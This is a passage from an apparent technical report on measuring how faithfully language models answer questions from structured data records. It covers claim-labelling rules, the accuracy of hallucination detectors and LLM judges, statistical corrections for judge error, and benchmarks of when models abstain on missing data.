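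Before collecting any answers, the evaluator writes three short notes. The first describes the record, which covers a circle with a 300-metre radius and lists every type of amenity the map shows there. The second lists the relevant facts, which are the pharmacies, the restaurant, the taxi ranks and the residential roads. The third lists what a verdict would need but the record lacks, such as rents and the distance to a campus.

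The annotators then split each answer into claims and label them under a written rule:

1. Accept a restatement of a field, including rounded numbers and synonyms.
2. Accept arithmetic on fields and comparisons between them.
3. Accept an inference from general knowledge only if the annotator can write down the missing premise, the premise holds for cities in general, and the answer signals doubt with a word such as "probably".
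4. Reject a claim that depends on a local fact missing from the record.
5. Reject a verdict unless the user has supplied a standard and the record has the facts needed to apply it.
6. For a missing amenity, accept "the map shows none within 300 metres", but not "there is none".

Under this rule, "people probably live here" is acceptable, given the premise that residential roads serve homes. "Mostly residential" fails as written because it is not hedged. "Quiet" also fails, since some residential roads are noisy and the record has no noise measurements.

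When Kochelka and colleagues asked models to restate triples, they banned all inference and generalisation in the prompt. That stricter rule suits restatement, but here it would make even "people probably live here" an error, and a model could tell the student little of use beyond listing the fields.

Two annotators label every claim independently. For each claim they accept, they note the field or write out the premise, which makes it easier to see why they disagree. A third person settles the remaining differences, as in RAGTruth. The evaluator reports agreement separately for contradicted and unsupported claims, because Song and colleagues' results suggest that unsupported claims are harder to label consistently.

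Each answer then gets a grounded share, a coverage score and a label for its verdict. The table applies the protocol to the invented answer and to two alternatives:

| Answer | Grounded share | Coverage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The area has four pharmacies and two restaurants. It is mostly residential and quiet, so it suits university students." | 20% | 25% | Unsupported |
| "The area has four pharmacies." | 100% | 25% | None, so the answer doesn't address the question |
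| "The area has four pharmacies, one restaurant, two taxi ranks and some residential roads. The record has no rents or distance to a campus, so I can't tell whether it would suit a student." | 100% | 100% | Abstains and names the missing facts |

Rule 5 allows a verdict when the question supplies the standard and the record contains the facts needed to apply it. If the student had written "I only need a pharmacy and a taxi rank nearby", the claim "Yes, it suits you" would be supported, because the record shows both.

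## How far can automatic grounding scores be trusted?

*LLMs as Span Annotators* reports that checking a thousand texts written from data costs about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Most published hallucination rates therefore come from automatic scorers, whose errors affect those rates.

Automatic scorers are either detectors, which are usually small models trained to check text against a source, or judges, which have had no such training and rely on their instructions. Well-known detectors include HHEM from the software company Vectara, the model introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024), and a newer one presented in *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026).

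| Scorer | Parameters | Takes in | Returns | Training for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 110 million (open version) | A source text and a summary or claim | A score from 0 to 1; below 0.5 counts as hallucinated | RAGTruth and other data, mostly undisclosed |
| MiniCheck | 770 million (a later version has 7 billion) | A document and a sentence | A score; above 0.5 counts as supported | About 35,000 examples, all prose |
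| HalluGuard | 4 billion | A document and a claim | "Grounded" or "hallucinated", with a justification | About 75,000 examples made from web pages |
| Judge | Usually many more | Instructions, a source and an answer | Whatever the instructions ask for | None |

MiniCheck and HalluGuard were trained only on prose, so a source line such as "pharmacies: 4" is unlike their training data. HHEM may have been trained on some records, because RAGTruth includes business data. MiniCheck and HalluGuard also give contradicted and unsupported claims the same label, so their output can't be used to count the two separately.

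Checking a claim about records often takes arithmetic, as with "There are four times as many pharmacies as restaurants", and these detectors handle arithmetic badly. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) turned school maths problems into 2,634 claims, half of them true. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck got 51.3% right and their own 1-billion-parameter detector 52.2%, when guessing would get 50%. Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to the training data raised their detector's score to 61.0%.

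On prose, small detectors now match the large judge models of 2024. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of hallucinated texts that the scorer flags) and specificity (the share of grounded texts that it accepts). Guessing gives 50%. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people checked against documents, HalluGuard scores 77.1%, narrowly ahead of GPT-4o, an old model, at 75.9%. In a 2025 preprint, Bergeron and colleagues reported 75.7% for HalluGuard, just behind GPT-4o, and 77.4% for MiniCheck. Specialised training matters, since Llama 3.2 1B, a general model used as a judge, scored 50.3%.

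### Hard cases and annotated examples

The same kinds of scorer did little better than chance on a harder test. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries by ten models and kept the articles on which five popular scorers disagreed most. Experts then labelled 660 summaries of 66 articles. The best scorer, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, and the open version of HHEM had 51.4%.

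The way the summaries were selected explains part of this. When two scorers disagree about whether a summary is hallucinated, exactly one of them is right, so on a set made up only of disagreements their accuracies must average 50%. FaithBench is a little less strict, because the scorers had to disagree on only seven of the ten summaries of an article. The cases also seem to be hard, because the three versions of MiniCheck, which took no part in the selection, still scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. Even the experts, when they worked separately, sometimes agreed no more than chance would predict, and their agreement rose only after they discussed their differences.

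*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from a method called FaithJudge. Before the judge scores a summary, it sees other models' summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. With nine such examples, o3-mini scored 84.0% on FaithBench's clear cases, while no scorer without examples got above 68.8%. When the team also counted borderline summaries as hallucinated, o3-mini scored 77.6% with examples and 65.2% without.

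In the same comparison on RAGTruth's descriptions of businesses, where the source is a JSON record, o3-mini's balanced accuracy was 75.1% without examples and 85.1% with them. But FaithJudge needs annotated answers about the same record it is testing. A developer with a fixed set of test records can have these annotated once, but an application that receives a new record with every question can't use the method.

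Even good judges disagree about how much hallucination there is. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's answers, and their own, on 511 summaries, answers and descriptions. The table gives the share that each judge flagged:

| Model that wrote the answers | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
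| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

O3-mini's hallucination rate is more than three times as high under one judge as under another, so a rate means little unless the judge is named. The ranking of models varies less, since every judge puts Llama 4 Maverick last.

### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara's public ranking of models depends on a single detector, HHEM. Each model summarises the same articles, HHEM scores the summaries, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Articles that a model declines to summarise don't count towards its rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

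In 2025 Vectara replaced its test articles because the top models' rates had become too close for the old set to separate them. The old set had 1,000 articles, with a median length of about 217 words. The new one has more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and covers fields such as law, medicine and finance. On the new set, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%. Rates rose sharply because the articles changed, not because the models had become worse, so old and new rates can't be compared.

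Vectara reports that hallucination rates rise with the length of the article. The models may make more mistakes on long articles, but HHEM may also miss supporting passages in them and wrongly flag claims as unsupported. Without human labels for short and long articles, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributes. On the old articles, Tamber and colleagues compared the leaderboard's order of ten models with the order from human labels. The two orders disagreed on 16 of the 45 pairs of models, while FaithJudge's order disagreed with the human one on 6. Every article is prose, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well models stay grounded in data records.

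### Newer results on records

Scorers built or tested for structured data haven't done clearly better. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that matches the values in an answer to the fields of a source, allowing for small differences and simple arithmetic. It caught 95.2% of the faulty business descriptions it was tested on from RAGTruth, and 65.4% of its flags were right, for an F-score of 0.776. The paper calls this a strong signal, but 68.6% of the business descriptions in RAGTruth as a whole are faulty. If the test portion is similar, a program that flagged every description would have an F-score of 0.81. The system's AUC of 0.667 is a better guide, and it shows only a modest ability to tell good descriptions from faulty ones.

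*Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) reports that a plain language model used to detect hallucinations in answers drawn from triples was right in 66% to 71% of cases. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) presents a detector for tables and graphs that uses signals inside the answering model. This detector beat methods based on the model's confidence, but it requires access to the model's internals.

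*LLMs as Span Annotators* made the closest comparison between models and people. In the study, 45 crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test marked the errors in 1,200 texts about weather, phones and football matches, written from data. Six models did the same. The best, o3-mini, had an F-score of 0.33 against the crowdworkers' marks, and the stronger models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

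A model's agreement with crowdworkers does not prove that its marks are right. The researchers re-examined 108 of the models' marks and 108 of the crowdworkers', and found that 48% of the models' marks and 45% of the crowdworkers' were fully correct. Accuracy also varied greatly between models. Of 18 marks by each, GPT-4o got 10 plainly wrong and o3-mini none, though some of o3-mini's had the wrong category or were impossible to decide.

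The guidelines also told annotators to ignore subjective statements, such as "a lightweight smartphone", so an annotator might well leave "suits university students" unmarked. The study is good evidence about misreported temperatures and scores, but it barely tests hallucinated conclusions.

### Why high agreement can hide a bias

Before relying on a judge, researchers usually compare its labels with people's. Raw agreement is the share of items on which they match. It can be high for a worthless judge. If 90 of 100 claims are supported and the judge accepts everything, it agrees with people 90% of the time and never catches an error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

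κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. For the judge that accepts everything, both are 0.9, so κ = 0.

Kappa needs a fixed list of items to label, so it doesn't suit tasks where annotators choose which words to mark. For those tasks, researchers measure how much the marks overlap, and the result depends heavily on the rules. In an illustration from *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), the same detector output scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks cover characters, words, names or whole sentences. They conclude that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and that scores from different benchmarks are rarely comparable.

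A judge can have a high kappa and still be biased in a way that depends on what the experiment varies. Suppose a model answers questions about 100 original records and 100 counterfactual ones, and people find 20 hallucinated answers in each group. The judge's labels match theirs, except that it also flags 10 good answers about counterfactual records because it treats their contents as false. Raw agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.86, which most researchers would call excellent. But the measured hallucination rate is 20% for original records and 30% for counterfactual ones, and the difference comes entirely from the judge's errors. A bias like this could help explain why Kochelka and colleagues' two judges disagreed about the effect of counterfactual triples.

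The obvious precaution is to work out sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition, and for each model if the study compares models.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are known, one can work back from the measured rate to the true one. Let π be the true share of hallucinated answers and m the share that the judge flags. The flags include real hallucinations and false alarms:

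m = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula comes from medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judges. With 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a measured rate of 15%,

π = (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.70 ≈ 7%

So the true rate is less than half the measured one. Out of 1,000 answers, about 71 are hallucinated and the judge flags 57 of them, but it also flags 93 of the 929 good answers. More than 60% of its flags are false alarms. This judge overstates any true rate below one third and understates any rate above it. It also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as 7.

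Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a labelled sample, which adds uncertainty. For n judged answers and a labelled sample with n₁ hallucinated and n₀ good answers, Lee and colleagues' method gives approximately

standard error = √[ m(1 − m)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval in the example is about 7% plus or minus 8.5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly 16%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels would put 160 of the 200 on good answers, which would narrow the margin to about 7 points.

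Someone with 200 human labels may get a more precise estimate without the judge. Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers by hand and counting the hallucinated ones gives a margin of error of only about 3.6 points at the same true rate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat one based only on human labels. By their formula, at a true rate of 7%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need more than 94% on both to improve on human labels alone, even with unlimited answers to judge. A less accurate judge can help when the true rate is closer to 50%.

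### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the labelled answers as on the answers under test. FaithJudge's results show that this assumption can fail. On FaithBench's clear cases, it flagged 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and accepted 176 of 203 good ones, a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%. A judge with that specificity should flag about 13% of answers even from a perfect model. But on Tamber and colleagues' leaderboard, which draws mostly on RAGTruth, it flagged only 7.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. The formula then gives a true rate of −8%, which is impossible. The judge presumably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary answers than on contested ones, so error rates measured on hard cases don't apply to ordinary answers.

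The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. Its denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. As the denominator approaches 0, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to test questions with known solutions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. This judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single pair of error rates could fit both.

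The problem was harder to detect in mathematics, because the judge's error rates didn't differ clearly between the two models. Their true accuracy was almost identical, but applying the same correction to both still showed Gemma significantly behind.

Fiedler got better results by labelling a sample of each model's own answers and using another estimator, PPI++:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

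The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge leaves the estimate close to the plain human rate instead of distorting it. In biology, this method put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues show that estimators of this type go wrong if the labelled sample has a different true rate from the rest. Drawing the sample at random from the answers under test avoids that problem and also protects the simpler formula against unrepresentative hard cases.

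Neither method can correct for errors in the human labels. If people accept "suits university students" because it sounds reasonable, a judge that accepts it too will appear to have perfect specificity on such claims.

### How many records, and how many answers to each question?

With one answer per record, the number of records needed for a 95% margin of d is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected hallucination rate. At 20%, a margin of 5 points takes about 246 records and a margin of 3 points about 683. These figures assume perfect labels, so judge error would raise them. If 100 answers contain no hallucination at all, the true rate could still be about 3%.

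It is tempting to reach these numbers by counting claims instead of records. But claims about one record tend to stand or fall together. A model that misreads a missing field as zero may repeat the mistake in every answer about that record, and a record with a confusing layout may cause several errors at once. If each record contributes k claims and the correlation between claims from the same record is ρ, then

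effective number of claims = total claims / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If 50 records have 20 claims each, and the correlation between claims from the same record is 0.2, the 1,000 claims provide only as much information as about 208 independent ones. At a 20% error rate, the margin of error is then 5.4 percentage points instead of 2.5.

An evaluator doesn't have to know ρ to allow for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers. For records, the procedure would be:

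1. Draw records at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, and keep every claim about each record drawn.
2. Calculate the judge's hallucination rate on those claims.
3. Draw new values for sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the limited number of labelled claims.
4. Apply the correction, and repeat all of this 10,000 times.

The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Two models being compared should answer questions about the same records, and each draw should use the same records for both.

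A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may abstain on one occasion and invent a verdict on the next. A measured hallucination rate of 20% could therefore mean that the model always hallucinates on one record in five, or that it hallucinates one time in five on every record. Telling these cases apart requires more than one answer per record. Someone who asked about the same record ten times would have a 20% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer in the first case, but an 89% chance in the second.

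The formula for claims also applies to repeated answers. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, five answers about each of 100 records give as much information as about 167 independent answers, and more repeats cannot raise that figure above 200. Adding new records therefore improves an estimate of the overall rate more than repeating questions does. Repeats are useful for testing whether a small change to a particular record, such as replacing "Fatih" with an invented name, changes the verdict, because a single pair of answers could differ by chance.

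## How can one test whether a model admits that data are missing?

An evaluator can test whether a model admits that data are missing by asking it the same question about two versions of a record, one complete and one without the field that decides the answer. A model that relies on the record should answer the question about the complete version and abstain on the other. If it says "yes" to both, its correct answer about the complete version may also have been a guess.

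The original student question sets no standard, so adding fields to the record would not make it answerable. Suppose the student instead writes, "I need a campus within 2 km, a room for under 10,000 lira a month and a bus stop within 300 metres. Would this area suit me?" The evaluator then adds three invented fields to the city record and varies them:

| Campus | Monthly rent | Bus stop | A good answer |
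|---|---|---|---|
| 900 m | 8,500 lira | 150 m | "Yes, it meets all three of your conditions." |
| 900 m | 14,000 lira | 150 m | "No, the rent is above your limit." |
| 900 m | (removed) | 150 m | "The campus and the bus stop are close enough, but the record has no rents, so I can't tell whether the area would suit you." |
| 6 km | (removed) | 150 m | "No, the nearest campus is 6 km away." |
| (removed) | (removed) | (removed) | "The record has nothing on campuses, rents or bus stops, so I can't tell." |

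The version with the high rent detects a model that answers "yes" to everything, as ChatMap did in its published verdicts. In the version with the distant campus, the question can be answered even with the rent removed, because the area fails the student's conditions whatever the rent is. Abstaining there would be a mistake. Removing a field makes a question unanswerable only if two possible values for that field would lead to different answers.

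Some fields, such as rent, are easier to remove than others because a missing value can't plausibly mean zero. A missing count might mean zero, so for counts the evaluator has to say in the prompt what a missing entry means.

A model can also answer from a related field when the one it needs is missing. Without the bus stop field, the record still lists two taxi ranks, and a model might use those instead. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from a database of orchestras. The question was about the average attendance capacity of the shows, but the database had only a column for attendance. The system averaged that column and returned 1326.4.

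When a field is missing, the most useful answer is usually a partial one that gives what can be concluded from the record and says what is missing. An evaluator should check whether the model identifies the right gap, as well as whether it abstains. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) does this for maths problems by reporting how often a model correctly explains why a problem has no answer. If only the rent were missing, a model that abstained because "the record has no information about campuses" would get credit for abstaining but not for its reason.

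### Why the question has to stay the same

If the unanswerable questions in a test are worded differently from the answerable ones, a model can learn to abstain without using the data. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to answer questions about a robot's surroundings seemed to abstain reliably, but they did almost as well when the researchers swapped the images at random or removed them. A simple classifier given only the question text matched their performance.

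Database questions have had the same problem. EHRSQL is a collection of questions that hospital staff would like to ask of patient records. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024) report in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* that simple filters based on word sequences and model scores could pick out most of EHRSQL's original unanswerable questions. For the 2024 competition, they added harder ones, including questions about columns that don't exist.

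In a paired test, the wording is identical, so it cannot reveal which record lacks data. The record's length still might, since the incomplete copy is always one field shorter. The evaluator can prevent this by also removing an irrelevant field, such as the pharmacies, from some of the complete records. A model that abstains on those is reacting to the missing field rather than working out whether it matters.

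### Scoring answers and abstentions together

Two rates describe how a model handles missing data:

abstention recall = unanswerable questions on which the model abstains / all unanswerable questions

needless abstention = answerable questions on which the model abstains / all answerable questions

Neither abstention recall nor the number of needless abstentions is enough alone, because a model that always abstains has perfect recall and one that never abstains has no needless abstentions. The reliability score from *TrustSQL* combines the two. It gives 1 point for a right answer or a right abstention, 0 for a needless abstention, and −c for a wrong answer or any answer to an unanswerable question, then averages the points over all questions.

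Suppose two models each answer 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, and c is 1:

| | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Answerable: wrong | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Answerable: abstained | 0 | 15 | 100 |
| Unanswerable: answered | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Needless abstention | 0% | 15% | 100% |
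| Combined score | −20 | 135 | 100 |

A would rank first on a test with only answerable questions, with 90% accuracy to B's 80%, but its combined score is 155 points below B's and also below that of a program that never answers.

The result depends on the penalty c and the mix of questions. B's score is 160 − 25c, so B would score higher by always abstaining if c were above 2.4. Evaluators should therefore set c before seeing any results, based on how much harm a wrong answer does. The share of unanswerable questions matters less in this example. If each model's error rates stayed the same, A would outscore B only if fewer than about 3% of the questions were unanswerable.

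Paired questions allow a stricter measure. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports dual accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. Both A and the program that always abstains would score 0%. B would score between 60% and 80%, depending on how often its correct answers and correct abstentions occur in the same pairs.

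### AbstentionBench and newer models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention so far, covering 20 models and 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others lack information needed for an answer. In one, the model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but is not told the dog's weight. Questions of this kind are the closest to a record with a missing field, and they appear in thirteen parts of the benchmark, according to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026).

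For the models tested, most of them from 2024, abstention recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. On average, Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues also report that training for reasoning, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, reduced abstention by 24% on average. They compared two reasoning models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, with the versions those models were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Sometimes they expressed doubt while working through the problem but still gave a definite answer.

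One of the benchmark's smaller experiments followed Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, through its stages of training. Fine-tuning on examples improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The team suspects this happened because the training data contained few such questions. ChatMap's training set had a similar gap by design, but nobody isolated the cause in either case.

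Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each response was an abstention, and its labels were correct for 88% of a sample that people had checked. It counted partial answers as abstentions, which suits the student example but means a model could also get credit for adding a caveat to an unsupported verdict.

Newer models still have this weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the questions came from AbstentionBench. The other half were school maths problems, some of which lacked one number needed for the solution, much as a record can lack the field that decides the answer. The prompt warned that information might be missing, but the reasoning versions were still better at answering than at abstaining.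 The ordinary versions tended to be better at abstaining.

The reasoning models' working typically mentioned the gap within the first quarter and then continued. The models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in the study. The people had an easier task, though, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" and then explain their choice.

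Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested 13 recent models on 614 questions about X-rays and other scans. Physicians had written the questions without seeing the reports, so a quarter of them had no answer there. The usual F1 score for this task gives full marks for a right abstention, nothing for a wrong decision about whether to answer, and otherwise measures how many words the answer shares with the correct one. The table gives five of the models:

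| Model | F1 | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.717 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.710 | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.676 | 26.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.669 | 16.2% | 14.1% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.588 | 18.2% | 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same F1, but Maverick answered nearly twice as many of the unanswerable questions, a difference that the F1 scores alone don't show.

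The same study shows why an evaluator should check needless abstention whenever abstention recall improves. When Sinha and McDonald added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt, the 13 models together gave 55 fewer answers to unanswerable questions. But they also withdrew 272 answers to answerable ones, and about three-quarters of those had scored at least 0.5 for word overlap. The models became more cautious but not noticeably better at telling which questions the report could answer.

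### When related text is not enough

A record can contain a lot of information about an area and still lack the fact needed to answer a question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using prose passages in *Sufficient Context*. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. An evaluator can therefore judge whether a context is sufficient without knowing the right answer.

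*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient passages with the question of which famous laboratory housed the room that the "404" error code is supposedly named after. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that explains what a 404 error means is relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

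People labelled 115 questions in this way, and Joren and colleagues tested several models from 2024 on them. The smallest was Gemma 2, which has 27 billion parameters and is larger than the small models discussed here.

| Model | Context | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Sufficient | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Insufficient | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
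| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

Gemma made the most mistakes when the context was sufficient, but Gemini 1.5 Pro made more than Gemma when it was insufficient. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so a 6-point gap between the two models is a difference of three questions.

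In a study of grounding, the "correct" column needs care because it includes answers that are factual but not grounded. GPT-4o answered 23.1% of the questions correctly from insufficient context, so it must have used its memory, guessed, or filled a gap in the reasoning. If such answers count as failures to abstain, GPT-4o failed on 38.5% of the questions it should have declined, and Gemma failed on 44.2%.

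Related text may make a model less likely to abstain. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because in the study's charts the first rate covers every question, while the second covers only those for which the search failed to find enough information.

The same study includes results for a small model, Mistral 7B, on questions that require combining several facts. With the supplied passages, it answered 28.8% correctly, abstained on 11.8% and got 59.4% wrong. An automatic rater classified the passages as insufficient for 55.4% of these questions. So even if every abstention was justified, Mistral's abstention recall was at most about 21%.

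### Tests on graphs and databases

Tests on structured data are closer to the city record, although none of the tests below removes a single field and repeats the question. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) gave a set of triples and a question to Llama 4 Scout, which isn't a small model (109 billion total parameters). The model had to choose its answer from the entities in the triples or reply "unknown". The search that selected the triples often missed the correct answer, which accidentally made those questions unanswerable.

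| Test set | Abstained, answer absent | Abstained, answer present | Wrong answers, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 39.1% | 3.6% | 38.7% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 55.4% | 11.2% | 42.4% |
| PUGG (in Polish) | 39.6% | 1.0% | 42.5% |

The last column is a share of the model's answers, excluding abstentions. When the correct entity was absent, every answer was wrong by definition, so the abstention rate is the informative figure. On two of the three test sets, the model answered about 60% of the questions it should have declined.

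A record can contain the right entity and still not answer the question, because the triple linking that entity to the question may be missing. In the city record, "Fatih" could appear as a district name without any information about its rents. Some of the abstentions and wrong answers in the "present" columns may therefore come from records that lacked the answer. Starting with a complete graph and removing the triple needed to answer the question would avoid this problem.

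With databases, a model usually sees only the names of the tables and columns, not the values. It has to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, or abstain. Half of the questions in *TrustSQL* are unanswerable, so always abstaining scores 50 out of 100 whatever the penalty for errors. *TrustSQL* tested 14 systems on four groups of databases, using models such as T5 with 3 billion parameters and GPT-3.5. With a penalty of 10 points per error, only two of the 56 results were above 50. One of them, 50.1, came from a system that answered a single question correctly and abstained on the rest.

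The systems in the EHRSQL competition did better, partly because they could train on thousands of questions about the same database. One-fifth of the 1,167 test questions were unanswerable. The organisers published each team's score with several penalties, and from these one can work out how many errors each team made:

| System | Right answers and abstentions | Errors | Needless abstentions | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 10 |
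|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, fine-tuned (the winner) | 1,029 | 8 | 130 | 88.2 | 81.3 |
| T5 3B, fine-tuned | 804 | 29 | 334 | 68.9 | 44.0 |
| SQLCoder 7B, fine-tuned | 780 | 27 | 360 | 66.8 | 43.7 |
| SQLCoder 7B, not fine-tuned | 165 | 849 | 153 | 14.1 | −713.4 |
| Always abstaining | 233 | 0 | 934 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The fine-tuned systems built on small models made few errors by abstaining on more than a third of the answerable questions, compared with 14% for the winner. The two SQLCoder systems started from the same model but made 27 and 849 errors. They differed in fine-tuning, but the better one also combined several steps, such as checking whether a question was answerable. These results are from 2024, but they show that the system around a small model can matter as much as the model.

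### Asking about things that don't exist

Another way to test abstention is to put an invented name in the question. Zhu and Han (2025) did this in *REAL* for Beike, a Chinese property company, with questions about housing in Beijing. Some questions mentioned real housing developments, districts, hospitals or roads, and others mentioned plausible invented names. GPT-4 judged whether each response conflicted with a note on whether the name was real.

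| Model | Hallucination rate, real names | Hallucination rate, invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Beike's in-house model, version 1 | 0.61% | 60.91% |
| Beike's in-house model, version 2 | 0.66% | 69.17% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.00% | 81.93% |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.60% | 93.00% |

The two columns count different mistakes, so the in-house models' rates of under 1% and over 60% are not directly comparable. With a real name, a response conflicts with the note only if the model treats the place as fictional, so a model could describe a real development wrongly and still pass. With an invented name, the response fails if the model accepts the place as real. A model that accepted every name would therefore score 0% on real names and 100% on invented ones, which is close to what GLM-4-9B did. In the terms used above, version 1 of the in-house model had an abstention recall of about 39%.

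Version 2 answered 78% of the benchmark's questions about local facts in Beijing correctly, compared with 65% for version 1, but it accepted more of the invented names.

*REAL* gave the models no record in the prompt, so it tests what they remember rather than whether they are grounded. An evaluator could adapt it by supplying records for ten housing developments and asking about an eleventh. Any description of the eleventh would fail the test, and inventing its name would rule out memory as the source.

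## Do smaller models stay less faithful to the record?

Smaller models tend to misread a record more often than larger models from the same family. But a small model from one family can be more faithful to the record than a much larger model from another. Size is also a poor predictor of whether a model will agree with a user who contradicts the record.

The closest direct test is *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026), a successor to ChatMap that covers one point each in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi. To build each record, a program found the streets within a set walking distance (800 metres in Chicago, 400 in Paris and 300 in Hanoi) and counted the residents, buildings and amenities along them. It also calculated densities and ratios, so the models had no arithmetic to do. The prompt defined every field and included instructions to rely on the record first,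 use general knowledge only where the record lacked information, and never contradict the record.

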